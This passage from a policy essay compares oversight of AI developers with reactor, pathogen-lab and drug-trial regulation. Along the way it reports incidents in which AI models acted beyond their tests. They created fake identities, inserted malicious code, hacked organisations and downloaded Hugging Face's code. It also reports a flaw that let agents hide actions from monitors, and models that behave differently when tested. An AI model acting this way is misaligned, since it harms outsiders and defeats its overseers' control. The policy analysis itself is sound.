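Reactors, pathogen laboratories and pesticide trials also endanger neighbours who have not consented, so the lack of consent does not weaken the analogy with those regimes. Officials decide on the neighbours' behalf, and some rules give neighbours information or a voice, such as published permits for pesticide trials and outside members on biosafety committees. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards for AI must likewise cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases.

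Drug law is also stricter when people cannot consent, and requires written authorisation instead of a 30-day notice for emergency research on such patients. On the same principle, an AI company could file a notice for work that could harm only itself, and would need a licence for work that could harm outsiders. But it is hard to tell beforehand which work could harm outsiders. OpenAI expected its test environment to contain the July test, so it would probably have filed a notice.

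### Regulators who know less than the companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can check a reactor's shutdown margin with methods that engineers have used for decades. But many of the people who best understand the newest AI models work for the companies that build them, so an agency might approve a dangerous filing or hold up a safe one. This is a strong objection to licences and notices, which require an official to judge whether the work is safe. Registration, record-keeping and incident reports demand less expertise, since the official mainly checks whether the company complied.

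Governments can acquire some of this expertise. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. *Certified Safe* (2024) was an early argument for requiring government approval of the most advanced AI models, but it recommended several preparatory steps first. It also noted that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI.

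Lack of access may limit outside experts more than lack of skill. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI set the terms for the investigation of the July attack, limited its scope to a single week and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. A law could give outside experts access faster than an agency could train specialists.

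Expertise also protects less than this objection implies. British specialists reviewed the TGN1412 drug trial and missed the danger, but anyone who read the SL-1 reactor's log could have seen that its control rods were sticking more often. An AI inspector could have learned a great deal in June 2026 by asking OpenAI whether any model under test had reached the internet.

### Where AI is easier to oversee

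Investigators never learned why SL-1's central rod moved, because nobody survived to explain it and no instrument had recorded it. An AI company can store the commands its agents give. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). But logs help only if someone reads them, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not monitor its test systems by default and that tests sometimes produced more data than staff could follow. Closer monitoring also takes more computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its new controls, which include AI models that monitor other models, to add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training.

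Tests of a model are easy to repeat, whereas every extra observation in a drug trial exposes another person to the drug. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs on average. A company that runs the model 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A phase 1 trial that gives a drug to 80 people has only about an 8 per cent chance of revealing an equally rare reaction. The advantage is smaller if the model behaves differently in tests than in real work, and the repeated runs are safe only if the test environment contains the model.

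An AI regulator would also have few companies to watch, compared with the 230 organisations that the Federal Select Agent Program oversees. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with Congress. The bill is based on a framework that would cover only companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. With so few developers, a regulator could afford to station inspectors at each one, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The task would grow if training such models became cheaper.

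Finally, a developer can withdraw access to a model quickly and restore it later. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and blocked its researchers from using it. A laboratory cannot recall a virus that has infected someone, and nobody could remove the PCBs from every river. A regulator could therefore order a pause on weaker evidence than it would need to end a project, since a mistaken pause would delay the company's work without destroying the model. But a pause works only while the developer controls every copy, and it cannot undo what an agent has already done. By the time OpenAI shut down its prototype, the agents had already downloaded Hugging Face's source code.
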